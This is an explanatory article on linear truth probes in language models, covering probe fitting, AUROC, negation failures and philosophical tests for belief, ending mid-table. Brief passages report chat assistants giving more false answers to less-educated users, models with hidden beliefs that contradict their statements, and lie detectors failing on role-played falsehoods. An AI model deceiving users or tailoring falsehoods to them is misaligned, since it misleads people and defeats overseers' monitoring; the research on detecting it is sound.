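# Whether linear truth directions in language models are unified belief states or correlated features

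## What a truth direction is and how it is found

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. To make each prediction, it converts the text so far into long lists of numbers called activations. In 2023, several research groups showed that a very simple classifier using only these activations can often tell true statements from false ones. The classifier amounts to a single fixed direction in the space of activations, called a truth direction, and true statements tend to lie further along it than false ones.

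AI safety researchers care about truth directions because a model can output a falsehood for two different reasons. It may never have learned the fact, or its activations may represent the fact while something else in the prompt leads it to answer falsely. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites a finding that chat assistants give more false answers when the prompt includes the biography of a less-educated user, which is hard to explain by missing knowledge. A reliable way to read truth from a model's activations would distinguish the two cases. Whether a truth direction makes this possible depends on what the direction detects, which researchers dispute.

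### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Each token then gets a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector separately. In another of Keller and Eisenmann's examples, the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both sport and animals and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

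A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. If h_ℓ is the vector at one token after layer ℓ, then

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output of layer ℓ) + (feed-forward output of layer ℓ)

This running sum is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of models, describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. In work on truth directions, an activation is usually the residual-stream vector at one token after one layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), has 32 layers, and each vector contains 4,096 numbers. "The city of Paris is in France." is about eight tokens long, so the model computes about 256 activations for it, or roughly a million numbers. Anyone looking for a truth direction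 has to choose which tokens and layers to examine.

The token is the easier choice. Attention in these models only looks backwards, so the vector at a token can draw only on that token and the ones before it. At "Paris" the model has not yet processed "France", so the vector there cannot reflect whether the sentence is true. Only the vector at the last token can draw on the whole statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) give this reason for reading the last token in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*.

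Marks and Tegmark tested this on LLaMA-2-13B, an older Meta model. They ran it on a prompt that ended with the false claim "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a request for a verdict, then ran it again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the claim true. They then repeated the Chicago run many times, each time replacing a single activation, at one token and one layer, with its counterpart from the Toronto run, and measured how far the output shifted from FALSE towards TRUE. Replacing activations over the city name shifted the output, as did replacing those at the very end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Replacing activations over the statement's last word and its full stop also worked, up to about layer 15, and Marks and Tegmark inferred that the model stores the statement's truth there. They preferred the full stop because activations over the last word sometimes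 grouped by the word itself, with statements ending in "China" clustering together whether true or false. The pattern was less regular in LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model of the family, where the information appeared at the full stop for statements about cities but not for Spanish–English translations.

Choosing a layer is harder. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used a layer slightly before the middle of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, which did almost as well as the best of the ten depths they tested. But a layer that works for one kind of statement may not suit another. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues could separate true from false city statements almost perfectly from layer 4 on, while the truth of arithmetic statements became readable only in much later layers.

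### Fitting a probe

The classifier is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, which is the dot product of the activation h with a weight vector w. To turn the score into a probability, Poulis and colleagues use

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here μ is the average activation over the training statements, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The vector w is the truth direction.

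A more flexible classifier would often score higher than a linear probe, but its score would be weaker evidence about the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes a test in which researchers train the probe on random labels and measure its accuracy. Linear probes tend to do badly on random labels, as they should, while more flexible probes can often memorise them. A flexible probe's success may therefore come from its own capacity rather than from anything in the model.

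The two usual methods for finding w use statements labeled true or false. Logistic regression searches for the w that makes the correct labels as probable as possible on the training statements. The mean-difference direction, which some papers call mass-mean, requires no optimization. It is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. Contrast-consistent search, a rival method, does not use labels.

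The two can disagree, and an invented example shows why. Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of 4,096, and a model produced these four activations.

| Statement | Activation | Mean-difference score | Logistic-regression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| Dortmund is in Germany (true) | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
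| Dortmund is in Greece (false) | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

In this example, making a statement true adds 2 to the first number of the activation, and naming the more famous city adds 4 to both numbers. The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the mean difference is (2, 0), which is exactly the direction in which truth moves the activation. But fame also raises a statement's score along this direction, so the false statement "Paris is in Japan" scores higher than the true statement "Dortmund is in Germany".

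Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1). Fame adds the same amount to both numbers, so subtracting the second from the first cancels it, and every true statement scores 1 while every false one scores −1. The function σ turns those scores into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. A longer vector in the same direction, such as (3, −3), would give 0.95 and 0.05 without changing how the statements rank.

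Adding (2, 0) to either false activation gives the activation of a true statement about the same city. No multiple of (1, −1) does that, although (1, −1) is the better classifier. Marks and Tegmark raise this as a weakness of logistic regression. When another feature overlaps with truth, the method tilts away from the truth axis to avoid the interference. They also show that if the mean difference is corrected for the way activations spread within each class, it points the same way as logistic regression for bell-shaped classes with equal spread. On real activations, the uncorrected mean difference classified new kinds of statement less well than logistic regression in LLaMA-2-7B, but about as well in the 13B and 70B models.

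### Scoring a probe

The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. The toy example has four true-false pairs. The mean difference ranks three of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75, and logistic regression ranks all four correctly, so its AUROC is 1. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

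An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates true statements from false ones but ranks them in the wrong order. For example, reversing the logistic-regression vector to (−1, 1) makes every false statement score above every true one, so the AUROC is 0 even though the two groups are as far apart as before. Poulis and colleagues observed this in practice when they fitted probes to plain city statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and applied them to versions containing "not". The AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10.

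AUROC depends only on the order of a probe's scores. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose it over accuracy because accuracy needs a cut-off between "true" and "false", and no single cut-off suits every probe and dataset. But a probe can have an excellent AUROC on new data and still put every statement on the same side of its original cut-off.

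Even a high probe score can come from patterns in the text alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, fitted classifiers to the text of Marks and Tegmark's statements, using only short runs of characters and words. Their accuracy was close to chance on most of the datasets, but it reached 0.97 to 0.99 on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". High probe accuracy on those comparisons is therefore very weak evidence about the model.

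A tougher test, called transfer, is to fit the probe on one dataset and apply it, unchanged, to another. Garg's text classifier, fitted on the number comparisons, fell to 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, whereas Marks and Tegmark's published probes reached 0.97. Wording cannot explain the probes' result, so the activations for the two kinds of statement must share something that correlates with truth, although the test doesn't show what.

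A probe can show that a model's activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov considers this a main limitation of probing. The probe is fitted separately and plays no part in producing the model's answers, and activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. In the synthetic experiments of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property of the input well above chance even when the property was random noise irrelevant to the network's task.

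Experimenters usually test whether a model uses a direction by steering. They add a multiple of the direction w to the activations h while the model runs, giving h + αw, and check whether the output changes. If steering makes the model label false statements TRUE, then something along that direction affects its answers.

### One belief, several signals or a coincidence of features

If a probe gives a high score to "The city of Paris is in France", that score alone doesn't show whether the probe has detected the sentence's truth or some other difference between it and its negation, "The city of Paris is not in France".

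The probe may have located a single internal state that functions as a belief. The model would then compute whether a statement is true, store the result in one place, and use that result whatever the subject. If so, the direction should score the negation of a true statement low, and it should still work on statements about arithmetic or Spanish vocabulary. An internal state needs more than good classification to count as a belief, and the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

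Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model has many truth directions of differing breadth. Some work across nearly every kind of statement and others only for one kind, such as facts about the world or rules of logic, and they exist side by side in the same activations. A probe fitted to sentences about cities would then probably capture a mixture of these directions. It could correctly classify a statement about Paris and its negation but fail on other kinds of statement. That failure would not prove that no broad direction exists, because the training data may not have isolated it.

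The third answer is that the probe may track some other property that correlates with truth in the data, rather than truth itself. Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" as a candidate. Paris and France often occur together, so a probe for association would score both "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France" high, and get the second one wrong. The likelihood of the text is another candidate, and it behaves similarly. Prompted with "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Across the city statements, the probability this model gives to a sentence correlates with truth at 0.85 when the sentence is affirmative and at −0.63 when it contains "not".

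Negated sentences are therefore a good way to detect these two confounds, but they miss others. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". The statement that Paris is in France is true, commonly believed and verifiable, while its negation is none of these, so testing more pairs like this would not show which property the probe had found.

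## What a direction would have to do to count as a belief

Better test sentences can narrow down which property a probe has found, but they still leave open whether the signal is a belief, because a signal can correlate with truth without being one. A fuel gauge's reading correlates with the level in the tank, but we don't take the car to have beliefs about petrol. On a functional account of the mind, a state is a belief because of what causes it and what it causes in turn.

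Suppose Ana reads on a bakery's door that it closes at six. The sign puts her in a state that, together with a wish for bread, causes her to leave home at half past five the next day. If the clock already shows seven, the same state leads her to conclude that the bakery is shut. On the functional account, any state that did all this would be the belief that the bakery closes at six, whatever it was made of.

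The philosopher David Lewis made this idea precise in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). He imagines a detective who tells the guests at a country house how X, Y and Z murdered Mr. Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The guests have never heard of X, Y or Z, but the story defines the names, because X is whoever did the things the detective attributes to X. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did what he attributes to X, Y and Z respectively, then X is Plum. The detective could also have begun with "There exist X, Y and Z such that", and Lewis calls this version the story's Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. For Lewis, everyday psychology is a story of this kind. It consists of platitudes about how perceptions cause mental states, how mental states cause one another and how they cause behavior, and "belief"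 names whatever fills the role these platitudes give to belief.

A state can count as a belief without fitting the role of belief exactly. If the detective gets one time wrong, the names still refer to the people who nearly match the story, and in *Reduction of Mind* Lewis allows that a state that fills a mental role imperfectly can deserve the name "well enough". It is harder to say what happens when two things fit the same role. In 1972 Lewis was inclined to think that if two trios fitted the detective's story, the names would refer to nobody, but he later leaned towards calling such names ambiguous. The same problem would arise for a model with several truth directions, each filling the role of belief in its own area.

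To count as a belief, a state in a language model should respond to evidence, fit with the model's other beliefs and guide what the model writes. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a model can respond to evidence even though its weights normally stay fixed after training, because it adapts to information in its prompt. They liken the weights to beliefs that a person holds without thinking of them, and the activations to beliefs in use at the moment. On this analogy, a truth direction would at best give access to beliefs in use.

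A probe's accuracy is weak evidence that a direction plays this role, because a probe may extract accurate answers from a model that never uses them. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates this with someone who forecasts stock prices using only an uncle's tips. The uncle is wrong so reliably that the forecaster does well by reversing every tip. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are the opposite of what he thinks, and he keeps buying stocks based on his original tips.

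### Whether a text predictor can have beliefs at all

Some critics think the search for a belief state is hopeless because a language model only predicts the next word. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that such a model is "a stochastic parrot" that stitches word sequences together from statistics, without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". An encyclopedia can contain the fact that Burundi is south of Rwanda without literally knowing it, and Shanahan thought the same was true of a bare language model.

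Levinstein and Herrmann answer that this argument confuses a system's goal with how the system reaches it. An investor may care only about profit but still earn it largely through beliefs about which firms will do well. Natural selection favors only survival and reproduction, and animals with accurate beliefs about their surroundings tend to do better at both. Accurate representations could help a model predict text in the same way. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a physics textbook, which is easier to continue for a model that represents some physics. Keller and Eisenmann also attribute the critics' argument to misconceptions about optimization.

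Goldstein and Levinstein's main example of such a by-product is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the board or the rules. Probes on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Training on prediction had therefore produced an internal record of something outside the text, and the model used it. Later researchers found that a collection of rules of thumb accounts for some of the model's legal moves, so the record may not explain everything the model does. A record of 64 squares is also much simpler than a general representation of which sentences are true.

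The reply establishes only that a text predictor could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann say that whether one does is largely an empirical question, because accurate beliefs are not always useful. They point to evolutionary models in which a creature does better with a fixed response than by learning about its environment, and to others in which misperceiving the stakes is an advantage. Similarly, knowing the facts helps a model continue a railway timetable, but knowing what the writer thinks helps it more with a post on a flat-earth forum. Training might therefore produce a state that tracks truth, one that tracks the writer's opinions, or both, and only examining the model's internals can settle which.

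Levinstein and Herrmann accept that one of the critics' worries remains. A sceptic could grant that a language model keeps track of something like truth and still deny that the state is about the world, or that it can be true or false. They think that to meet this objection, researchers would have to work out which hidden variables the model uses to predict text, and whether those variables amount to a model of the world.

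### Four criteria

People's choices can reveal what they believe. If someone is offered either a dollar if it rains tomorrow or a dollar if it snows, their choice shows which they think is more likely. A language model can't collect the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care, so Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for beliefs in a model's internal states, to which researchers have complete access. They set four requirements for a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each of these to a greater or lesser degree. Some of the requirements reflect what is useful to researchers, because Herrmann and Levinstein want a state that functions as a belief inside the model and that researchers can also read and use.

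Accuracy requires that the judgments a probe reads from the model's internal state be mostly right on questions the model ought to be able to answer. If a model represents truth badly but still performs well, something other than belief explains its performance. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the model's evidence, since an experimenter controls what a model reads and could feed it lies. They decided against this because reasonableness is harder to check and because true beliefs explain success better than reasonable ones do. The requirement applies only to suitable questions, just as someone interpreting an unknown language would start with sentences about whether it is raining before trying ones about monetary policy.

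The obvious test is to run the probe on labeled statements it has not seen. A finer-grained test, from Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper, gives the model a prompt about an urn containing only six yellow balls and four purple balls, followed by the statement that a ball drawn at random is purple. If the model's state represents degrees of belief, the probe should return about 0.4.

Labeled statements cannot separate truth from properties such as being verifiable, as Marks and Tegmark concede, because researchers can only label claims that are well settled. "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" can't go into the test set, although we would like to know a model's view on claims like this. Even claims treated as settled may not be. One widely used dataset includes the statement that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true.

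Coherence means logical consistency. If a model gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1. Rewording a sentence should not change its score, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same one. The method should also work on compound sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons for requiring coherence: standard theories of rational belief include it, a measurement that shifts with the phrasing is unreliable, and without it there is no single view of the world to ascribe to the model. Researchers can test coherence without labels. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" must still add up to 1. In Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments on LLaMA-30B,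 probes failed even on simple negations.

A state can also be coherent without representing truth. The two philosophers make the point with a short proof. Take any sentence x and any property P, such as being commonly believed. The opposite of "x is true and commonly believed" is "x is false or not commonly believed", and the probabilities of a claim and its opposite always sum to 1:

Pr(x ∧ P(x)) + Pr(¬x ∨ ¬P(x)) = 1

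A probe could give x and its negation probabilities that sum to 1, and so pass the negation test, without having isolated truth. The proof of this is less damaging to the test if the probe has to apply the same rule to both sentences. A probe that scored every sentence by whether it is both true and commonly believed would give low scores to an obscure truth and to its negation, and the two would sum to far less than 1. Obscure facts that the model knows are therefore a useful test.

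Herrmann and Levinstein's other example, truth "at world w", has no such flaw. In an imagined world with a flat earth, "The earth is flat" is true, its negation is false, and every compound sentence follows the rules of logic. A direction that tracked truth in that world would be coherent, and only the accuracy test would distinguish it from one that tracked truth in the actual world.

To be uniform, a direction must represent truth in the same way across subjects. A direction that separates true from false statements about cities but has to be reversed for numbers doesn't meet this requirement, because it has to be read in two ways. Uniformity would be very useful in practice, since researchers could read a model's beliefs on subjects where they have no labels. They can test for it by finding a direction on one subject and checking whether it works on others.

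Whether a direction counts as uniform depends on what investigators know. A single vector at a single layer would fail the uniformity requirement in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because Poulis and colleagues found different layers for cities and arithmetic. A rule that reliably predicted the right layer for each kind of statement might still meet it, since Herrmann and Levinstein would accept a more elaborate method if it worked across many domains. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and say that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but no single internal representation of them.

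The use condition is the closest of the four to Lewis's idea. It requires that the model tend to rely on the state, as one relies on a belief, when it chooses an output. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing this by editing activations. For example, a model is told that it is raining, that you don't want to get wet, and that you can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Before the edit, it recommends the umbrella. The experimenter then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the direction. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the direction affects its practical advice as a belief would.

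This test is more demanding than checking whether the model's verdict changes from TRUE to FALSE, since an edit could flip that word without affecting any of the model's information about umbrellas. But its results are harder to predict than those of a grammatical edit. When researchers change a model's representation of a noun from plural to singular, they know that "are" should become "is". They cannot predict the effects of a changed belief as exactly, because those effects also depend on the model's goal. For example, a truth-teller and a deceiver both benefit from true beliefs but write opposite things.

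### Divided belief

The demand for uniformity can be challenged because people's beliefs are not always unified. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis says he once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that a nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were parallel. These beliefs are inconsistent, but he never held all three at once. He describes his beliefs as broken into overlapping fragments, each internally consistent and active in different situations. One fragment included the street's direction, another included the railroad's, and both included the belief that the two were parallel. When the fragments were combined, his beliefs changed immediately, and he concluded that both the street and the railroad ran northeast–southwest.

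Philosophers have since extended the idea to people who have a piece of information for one purpose but not for another, such as someone who can type a password but can't recite it. By analogy, a model whose truth signals differ from topic to topic could have divided beliefs, and narrow directions like those Ying and colleagues describe might each belong to one fragment.

The analogy is imperfect because Lewis's fragments differ in content, while a failure of uniformity is a difference in how truth is encoded. A model might store truth about cities along one direction and truth about numbers along another, and still have consistent beliefs. It could also use a single direction for everything and contradict itself from one prompt to the next. Poor transfer is therefore weak evidence that a model's beliefs are divided or that it has none.

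One argument for requiring a direction to work across topics is that a signal limited to one topic is only a classifier of that topic. Suppose a direction separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan" but does not separate true from false statements about arithmetic or Spanish vocabulary. We can describe it completely as a detector of matching city–country pairs, without mentioning truth. A spell-checker also sorts words into right and wrong, but few people would say it has beliefs about spelling. Herrmann and Levinstein cite the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that isolated "beliefs" that do not cohere with others are not beliefs.

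We can decide between these readings by testing whether the narrow signal has effects outside its topic. If moving an activation along the city direction changes the language or currency that the model recommends to a traveler, the signal feeds into reasoning as a fragment of belief would. If it changes only the model's judgments of city sentences, "classifier" is the better word. Lewis's railroad suggests another test, which is to put two conflicting pieces of information into the same prompt and see whether the model revises one of them. Fragments of belief should adjust when they are brought together, but there is no reason to expect this of separate classifiers. If beliefs can be fragmented, a direction can count as a belief without working on every topic, but evidence that the model uses it becomes more important.

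Slightly rewording a prompt can change a model's answers, and Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They sketch two replies. The first is that each conversation involves a separate agent, so a chess session and a poetry session have different believers. The second is that the beliefs stay the same while the answers vary, for instance because the model is trying to please different users. If the second reply is right, some state in the model's activations should stay the same while the answers change, and a good truth direction could show whether one does.

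### What the rival explanations predict

A direction could also produce high probe scores on ordinary true statements by tracking how probable the text is, how strongly its words are associated, whether the sentence is affirmative, or what the speaker thinks. Each of these would give a different result from belief on some sentences, as these invented examples show.

| What the direction may track | Test sentence | Score if it tracks this | Score if it is a belief state |
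|---|---|---|---|
| Text probability | Humans use only ten percent of their brains. | High | Low |
| Association between words | France is in the city of Paris. | High | Low |
| Polarity | The city of Paris is not in Japan. | Low | High |
| A speaker's opinion | The earth is flat. (A flat-earther is speaking.) | High | Low |

Familiar wording makes text more probable, so a popular myth should have a high probability and a true but unusual sentence a low one. Spelling mistakes also separate probability from truth. "Teh city of Paris is in Frnace" is very improbable text but still true.

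A signal for association depends on which words occur together, regardless of how the sentence relates them. It should therefore give "France is in the city of Paris" nearly the same score as "The city of Paris is in France." The reversed sentence would be less probable as text, so it also helps distinguish association from text probability.

A direction that seems to track truth might only separate sentences with "not" from sentences without it, or it might track truth in affirmative sentences and reverse in negated ones. Either way, the true sentence "The city of Paris is not in Japan" scores low. Rewording it as "The city of Paris is outside Japan" keeps the meaning and removes the "not". A belief state should score the two versions similarly, but a signal that depends on the word "not" should score them differently.

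These three rivals also differ from belief in how editing the activations affects the model's output. Steering along a polarity direction might make a model write "not" more often, and steering along a text-probability direction might make its prose more or less conventional. Neither should change the model's advice about which currency to bring to Paris.

Opinion is the hardest alternative to rule out, because a speaker's opinions can be coherent, cover every subject and guide everything the speaker says. A model needs such a state to play a flat-earther well. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three language models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality. Many of the eight probes they tried failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when they had to distinguish right from wrong answers under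 the same character prompt. But a model may really hold the character's beliefs while in character, a view close to Goldstein and Levinstein's idea of a new agent in each conversation. Asking the model for a flight plan would help to test this. If the model, still in character, works out a route that makes sense only on a round earth, then some state other than the character's opinion is functioning as a belief.

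All of these comparisons need independent evidence of what the model believes, since a model that has absorbed the myth about brains would give that myth a high score under either hypothesis. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, obtained such evidence without a probe, using 13 models with hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Cooney confirmed each belief in the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, and checked that the belief carried over to tasks outside the original set. The belief thus had to show up in what the model did, as the functional account requires. Every detector based on activations or word probabilities did much worse on these models than on models merely told to lie. A detector that reads the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney's way of confirming beliefs favored those that appear in that reasoning.

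## Labelled probes and the problem of negation

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth value and changes little else, so negation is a simple way to test what a probe detects. Several early truth probes failed this test, and some scored below chance on negated sentences. Later experiments have explained much of that failure.

### A classifier for true and false sentences

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) starts from the argument that, to predict the next sentence well, a model needs some record of whether the last one was true. After producing "The sun orbits the Earth", a model is fairly likely to call this an old misconception, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to move on to the other planets.

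To look for that record, they assembled 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most subjects, they made true sentences from the rows of a table, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and false ones by swapping in a value from another row. ChatGPT supplied the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

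Their classifier was a small neural network, not a linear probe. It took the activation at the last word of a sentence and returned a probability that the sentence was true. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed just by matching cities to countries. Its average accuracy was 0.71 at the best layer of OPT-6.7b, an early open model from Meta, and 0.83 at the middle layer of Llama-2-7b, where it ranged from 0.69 for chemical elements to 0.92 for cities. Asking OPT-6.7b directly whether a sentence was true, with a few labeled examples in the prompt, gave an accuracy of only 0.54.

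A network like this can memorize its training labels, so Azaria and Mitchell also trained it on shuffled labels, as in the random-label test that Belinkov describes. The classifier reached 62.5% accuracy on its own training data, compared with 86.4% on the real labels. It could memorize a little, but too little to explain its results.

They also compared the classifier with the probability that OPT-6.7b assigns to a sentence. The model gave "The Earth is flat" more than ten thousand times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", but the classifier scored them 0.03 and 0.62. Misspelling Kevin Durant's name as "Duarnt" made "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" about 190 billion times less probable, and the classifier still scored it as true, at 0.71. The researchers chose this handful of sentences themselves, and only two contain a negation, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer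 Aniston is not an actress". Both are false and both scored low, but a classifier that gave every negated sentence a low score would produce the same result.

### The same facts with "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt this classifier for Meta's LLaMA-30B. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.97 on affirmative statements about subjects left out of training. They then negated some of the scientific facts and company statements, producing sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested it on them. About half of the negated statements were true.

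| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, more training data | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, more training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 56 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 60 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Five of the six scores on negated statements are below chance when the training data contain only affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann then added correctly labelled affirmative versions of the test facts, such as "The earth orbits the sun", to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about a different subject, companies. The classifier still did little better than guessing on the negated facts.

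They concluded that the classifier had probably learned a feature that only correlates with truth in the training data, and they compared it to an image classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the grass or sand behind them. Their candidates include "true and contains no negation" and "true and expressed in the style of Wikipedia". A classifier that detected either feature would score well on the original sentences.

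Two features of the design weaken that conclusion. The enlarged training set had roughly 16,000 affirmative statements and only 550 negated ones, so errors on negated sentences added very little to the training loss. Levinstein and Herrmann also examined only three layers, all among the last nine, whereas Azaria and Mitchell got their best result for Llama-2-7b in the middle of the network.

Levinstein and Herrmann found a related failure in contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels so that its probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to one. On LLaMA-30B, CCS's accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest score the method can get. In the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. Each pair adds up to about one, as the method requires, but the probe was only detecting the negation.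 CCS subtracts each group's average activation and rescales in order to hide which sentence is negated, which didn't work in these experiments.

### Cities, Spanish words and numbers

Marks and Tegmark thought part of the trouble was Azaria and Mitchell's statements, which they called "confusing". One of the true ones is "The llama has a diet of herbivore". Marks and Tegmark instead wrote simple statements from fixed templates. One set covers cities of more than 500,000 people, with statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine". Another gives the English meanings of common Spanish words, and a third compares two numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine.

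They also tried to remove shortcuts. China has many large cities, so picking false countries evenly would have made most sentences ending in "China" true. To remove that clue, they picked each false country as often as it appeared in the true sentences. They then added versions of the city and Spanish statements with "not", and paired "x is larger than y" with "x is smaller than y".

Before fitting any probes in *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, the top two directions were enough to separate true from false statements within each simple dataset, but the separating direction sometimes differed between datasets. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for plain city statements was opposite to the direction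 for negated ones. The two directions were roughly at right angles around layer 12 and lined up in later layers.

Model size had a similar effect on the number comparisons. In LLaMA-2-7B, the activations grouped by surface details, such as whether the sentence contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated in one direction for "larger than" and in the opposite direction for "smaller than". In the 70B model, they separated in the same direction for both. These sentences contain no "not", so the reversal can occur without that word.

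Marks and Tegmark explain the pattern with two features in the same activations. One correlates with truth in both datasets, while the other correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other. A feature for how closely the terms in a statement are associated would behave in the second way across city statements and their negations. The truth directions of the two datasets align if the first feature varies more and are opposed if the second does.

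If this is right, a probe fitted on statements together with their opposites should transfer better, because a feature that helps on one half of the training data hurts on the other. Marks and Tegmark mostly found this. Adding negated city statements to the training set raised average accuracy on other datasets, largely because the probes got better at negated Spanish translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, even though nothing else in the test data looks like a number comparison. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, every type of probe fitted to both kinds of comparison scored above 95% on Spanish translations. But in the 70B model, the mean-difference probe fitted to city statements and their negations performed poorly, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

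Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were just detecting how probable the text was. As with the city statements, the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement about a Spanish translation correlates positively with truth in affirmative sentences (0.95) and negatively in negated ones (−0.89). They fitted probes to 10,000 passages of nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. Those probes classified affirmative translations accurately but did worse than chance on datasets where the true sentences tend to be the improbable ones. Text probability therefore can't explain the probes that transfer well to negated statements, though it could explain some of the success of a probe tested only on affirmative ones. The probability direction was also surprisingly effective for steering.

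### Two directions in one activation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this pattern into a simple geometric account. Activations contain a general truth direction, G, which works the same way for every statement, and a second direction, P, which reverses when the statement is negated. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything else the activation encodes, the activation is

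a = tG + tpP

Four sentences about Paris cover all the combinations.

| Statement | t | p | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | G + P |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | −G − P |
| Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | G − P |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | −G + P |

Suppose a researcher fits a mean-difference probe to the two affirmative sentences. The difference between their activations is 2(G + P), and since its length doesn't affect the ranking, we can use w = G + P. The probe scores a negated statement at

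w · a = (G + P) · t(G − P) = t(|G|² − |P|²)

Here |G| and |P| are the lengths of the two vectors. If G and P are at right angles, the probe's score for an affirmative statement is t(|G|² + |P|²). The sign of this score is therefore always correct, but the sign for a negated statement depends on which vector is longer. The table shows this for three pairs of lengths.

| Length of G | Length of P | Paris is in France | Paris is in Japan | Paris is not in Japan | Paris is not in France | AUROC on negated statements |
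|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −5 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
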